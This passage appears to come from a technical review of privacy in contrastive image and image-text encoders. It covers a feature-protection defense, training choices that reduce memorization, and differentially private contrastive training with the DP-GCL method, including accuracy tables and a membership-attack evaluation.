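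The defense did much less against a different kind of attacker, a simple convolutional decoder that builds the picture in one step. The decoder's squared error was only about 16% higher on protected features than on unprotected ones, and its pixel error on protected features was slightly lower than the generator's on unprotected features. Pixel error favours blurry pictures, though, and by DreamSim the decoder's pictures from protected features were less like the originals, at 0.45 against 0.21 for the generator on unprotected features. The defense also added little protection by that measure, since the decoder had scored 0.36 without it.

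The researchers interpret the failure of both attackers as evidence that the defense removes information from the features. They correctly point out that no decoder can recover more about a picture than the features contain, but this doesn't tell us how much the features still contain. A decoder nobody has tried might recover more.

In a test on celebrity photographs, a face detector found a face in 70.2% of pictures rebuilt from unprotected features and in 19.8% of those rebuilt from protected ones. But even without the defense, the rebuilt faces resembled the right person only marginally more than chance, so this attack revealed almost no identity to begin with. The defense lowered the accuracy of predicting hair colour from the features only slightly, from 91.4% to 89.9%. The researchers present this as useful information that the defense preserves, but it also means that TrustCLIP offers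 little protection against attribute inference. The tests also don't cover an attacker who compares two protected embeddings directly to see whether they come from the same person.

The defense reduced performance more in a model that answers questions about pictures. Accuracy on a general test fell from 79.2% to 76.3%, while the DreamSim difference rose only from 0.32 to 0.39. Counting scores fell by 14.5% and text-reading scores by 12.2%, because both tasks need the fine detail that the defense suppresses. A stronger version of the defense raised the DreamSim difference to 0.62 but lowered the score on a broad test of abilities from 33.8 to 27.8.

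### Training choices that reduce memorization

The simplest way to reduce memorization is to stop training earlier. Liu, Jia and colleagues found that this lowered the accuracy of EncoderMI, but also that of classifiers built on the encoder. Meehan and colleagues found that VICReg's déjà vu score, their measure of memorization, tripled between 250 and 1,000 training passes.

Meehan and colleagues' experiments suggest several other changes, some of which reduce accuracy only slightly. VICReg's loss includes a weight for matching views, and memorization peaked near the recommended value of 25. Raising the weight reduced the memorization score considerably and barely changed a classifier's accuracy on new pictures. The test used 100,000 pictures, so the best value may differ for larger collections.

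Using the encoder's output instead of the projection head's removed most of VICReg's measured memorization but little of SimCLR's. It doesn't reduce accuracy, and for VICReg it raised classifier accuracy from 40.3% to 55.2%. A low memorization score doesn't guarantee safety, though, since Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training pictures from low-scoring encoder outputs.

Fine-tuning reduced memorization only briefly. Meehan and colleagues fine-tuned a VICReg encoder, already trained for 1,000 passes, to classify the same pictures. The déjà vu score fell during the first few passes while accuracy rose. After five passes the score began to climb, and after 20 it was almost back to its original level. A developer who measured memorization only after the first few passes would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had solved the problem.

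In *MultiMem*, Wang and colleagues target the training items that a model memorizes most. Their main method scores every item partway through training, moves the top 5% into separate batches and adds random noise to their embeddings for the rest of training. An alternative removes the most memorized items after training, then trains the model briefly on the rest. The table gives results for AudioCLIP, which matches sounds, pictures and text, trained on 8,732 city sounds.

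| Method | Memorization score | Successful searches | Accuracy of a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.332 | 36.9% | 76.7% |
| Noise on random items during training | 0.329 | 37.2% | 76.9% |
| Noise on the most memorized items during training | 0.262 | 43.3% | 80.8% |
| Removing the most memorized items after training | 0.282 | 39.3% | 78.6% |

The main method cut memorization by about a fifth and improved accuracy. Targeting the memorized items may not be necessary, though, because adding noise to every item in another experiment gave almost the same results, with memorization at 0.264 and accuracy at 43.1%.

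Wang and colleagues report 0.7% extra running time. That figure can only cover the scoring, because MultiMem also needs a reference model trained without the records, and training one could roughly double the running time. The evidence of better privacy is the MultiMem score rather than a weaker membership attack. The score depends on how closely an item's parts match, and noise in the embeddings may disturb the matching without removing every trace of the item. None of these training choices limits what a new attack could reveal.

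### Why a contrastive loss complicates private training

Differential privacy provides such a limit. A training algorithm A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection. At ε = 1, any attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most about 2.7% of members, which is e^ε times 1%. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the same attack could find every member without violating the guarantee.

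Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step. For each record, ordinary training calculates a gradient, a list of changes to the network's weights that would reduce the loss on that record. Private training shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, which is called clipping, then sums the gradients and adds random noise. Adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, and enough noise can hide that change. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) reports that each pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training and that accuracy often falls drastically.

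DP-SGD relies on each record affecting only its own gradient. In a contrastive loss, however, each record serves as a negative for every other record in the batch, so it appears in all of their loss terms. Adding one record to a batch of 1,024 can therefore change all 1,024 existing gradients. A gradient clipped to length C can change by up to 2C, if it reverses direction, and the new record adds a gradient of up to C. The total change can reach (2 × 1,024 + 1)C = 2,049C. Noise large enough to hide that would overwhelm the sum of the gradients, which is at most 1,024C long.

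Two earlier methods tried to avoid this problem. DP-CLIP sums the gradient over the whole batch and clips it once to a maximum norm of C. One record can then change the result by at most 2C, but a larger batch doesn't strengthen the signal because the clipped gradient can never exceed C. Logit-DP clips the gradient of each pairwise similarity before summing. This lets more signal accumulate, but the method needs more noise than DP-CLIP because each record is still compared with others across the whole batch.

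### Comparing records in small groups

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, propose a method called DP-GCL. It randomly divides each batch of records into groups, compares each record only with others in its group, and clips each group's gradient separately.

Splitting a batch of 1,024 into groups of 8 gives 128 groups. Each record now has 7 negatives instead of 1,023, and adding or removing it affects only its own group's gradient. The table shows why both changes are necessary.

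| Each record's comparisons | Gradients clipped | Longest possible sum | Largest change from one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 1,024, one per record | 1,024C | 2,049C |
| Whole batch | 1, for the batch (DP-CLIP) | C | 2C |
| Whole batch | 128, one per group | 128C | 256C |
| Own group of 8 | 128, one per group (DP-GCL) | 128C | 2C |

In the first three rows, the sum can be at most about half as long as the change that the noise must hide. With DP-GCL it can be 64 times as long, but only if every group's clipped gradient has length C and points the same way, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

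Smaller groups give more clipped gradients to add up, but they leave each record fewer negatives to learn from. On artificial data with batches of 1,024, accuracy was highest with 128 groups at the lowest noise level and with up to 192 at higher levels. On real data, groups of about 4 to 16 records worked best, and Li and colleagues used 16 in most of their main tests. They also add altered copies of the group's own records as extra negatives, which improves accuracy slightly without additional privacy loss.

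The groups must be random. Grouping similar records would give the encoder harder comparisons, but adding one record could then move others between groups and change several gradients at once. Trying several group sizes on the private data also uses up some of the privacy budget, so Li and colleagues recommend choosing the size in advance or on public data.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

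Li and colleagues tested DP-GCL on four image datasets and four datasets of images with text. For the image datasets, the table gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the embeddings. For the datasets with text, it shows how often the right text was among the ten best matches for an image. "Before training" means a network with random weights in the first four rows and OpenAI's released CLIP model in the rest.

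| Collection | Before training | Logit-DP, ε = 10 | DP-CLIP, ε = 10 | DP-GCL, ε = 1 | DP-GCL, ε = 10 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 76.0% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 30.6% | 32.1% | 35.1% | 37.6% | 42.3% | 60.3% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 50.5% | 51.4% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 59.1% | 88.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 69.7% | 65.7% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 78.4% | 83.6% |
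| PEDES (pedestrians) | 15.5% | 16.4% | 18.5% | 55.8% | 65.9% | 87.9% |
| RSTPReid (pedestrians) | 15.3% | 16.6% | 17.2% | 25.9% | 38.0% | 53.3% |
| Fashion (clothing and text) | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 11.9% | 26.3% | 51.9% |
| ROCO (radiology) | 20.5% | 19.7% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 37.5% | 58.3% |

DP-GCL beat DP-CLIP by an average of 5.6 percentage points on classification and 20.0 on retrieval, across both privacy budgets and all accuracy measures. It took 0.99 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.80 for DP-CLIP and about 60 for Logit-DP.

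The gap to training without privacy is still large. At ε = 10, DP-GCL achieved 23% to 70% of the improvement from non-private training, depending on the collection. At ε = 1, where the guarantee is much more meaningful, the radiology model improved by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 37.8 without privacy. The table may understate the gap, because non-private training was fairly short, at about 55 passes over CIFAR-10, and longer training could probably do better.

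Contrastive learning is attractive because it can produce general-purpose encoders, but private training has not yet produced a good one. Li and colleagues trained an encoder on ImageNet at ε = 10 and tested it on other datasets. A simple classifier using its embeddings reached 40.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.7% on Camelyon, where random weights gave the same result. A nearest-neighbour classifier on Camelyon did better than with random weights, improving from 52.4% to 59.9%. They did not have enough computing power to try larger-scale training.

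The comparison with earlier methods may also overstate DP-GCL's advantage. All the methods used the same training settings, and a learning rate that suits DP-GCL may be too high for methods with a weaker signal. The earlier methods' text-to-picture accuracy did fall to almost zero during training. Li and colleagues allowed for this by reporting each method's best retrieval accuracy at any point in training, but tuning the methods separately might have narrowed the gap.

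Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the reported results of 11 recent private training methods, but only 7 fully delivered their claimed improvements on other datasets or network designs. DP-GCL's lead of less than two points on EuroSAT at ε = 1 could be due to chance, since the accuracy table doesn't report variation between runs, but its lead of more than 40 points on PEDES is far too large for that.

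A developer who mainly wants the privacy guarantee could also drop the contrastive loss. Li and colleagues cite work that trains private encoders by filling in hidden parts of pictures or by writing captions. Each record has its own loss term in those tasks, so ordinary clipping works. Li and colleagues compare DP-GCL only with methods that keep the contrastive loss, so their results don't show which approach gives better features for the same privacy budget.

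### Who the guarantee protects

Li and colleagues also ran a membership attack on the image-text models, with full access to their weights and using each pair's loss. At a 1% false-positive rate, it found 10.4% to 65.2% of members when the models were trained without differential privacy, and at most 2.6% when they were trained with it at ε = 10. The measured protection was much stronger than the guarantee, which at ε = 10 doesn't rule out finding every member. But this was one fairly simple attack, and a better one might find more.

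The guarantee covers only the records used in private training. In the image-text tests, Li and colleagues started from CLIP, so the guarantee doesn't protect anyone whose pictures were among the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP. The guarantee also applies to each record separately, where a record is one picture or one picture with its text. If a patient contributed ten scans, a guarantee of ε = 1 per scan weakens to about ε = 10 for the patient, which in theory allows an attack to confirm that the patient took part.

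Differential privacy also does not stop someone from predicting a person's race or sex from the embedding of a new picture. It limits how much the encoder depends on any one training record, but the encoder can still learn to recognize an attribute from patterns that many records share. In Bajar and colleagues' matching tests, embeddings identified patients even though the encoders had never trained on their scans. Those patients already had better protection from training-set leakage than any privacy budget above zero could guarantee.
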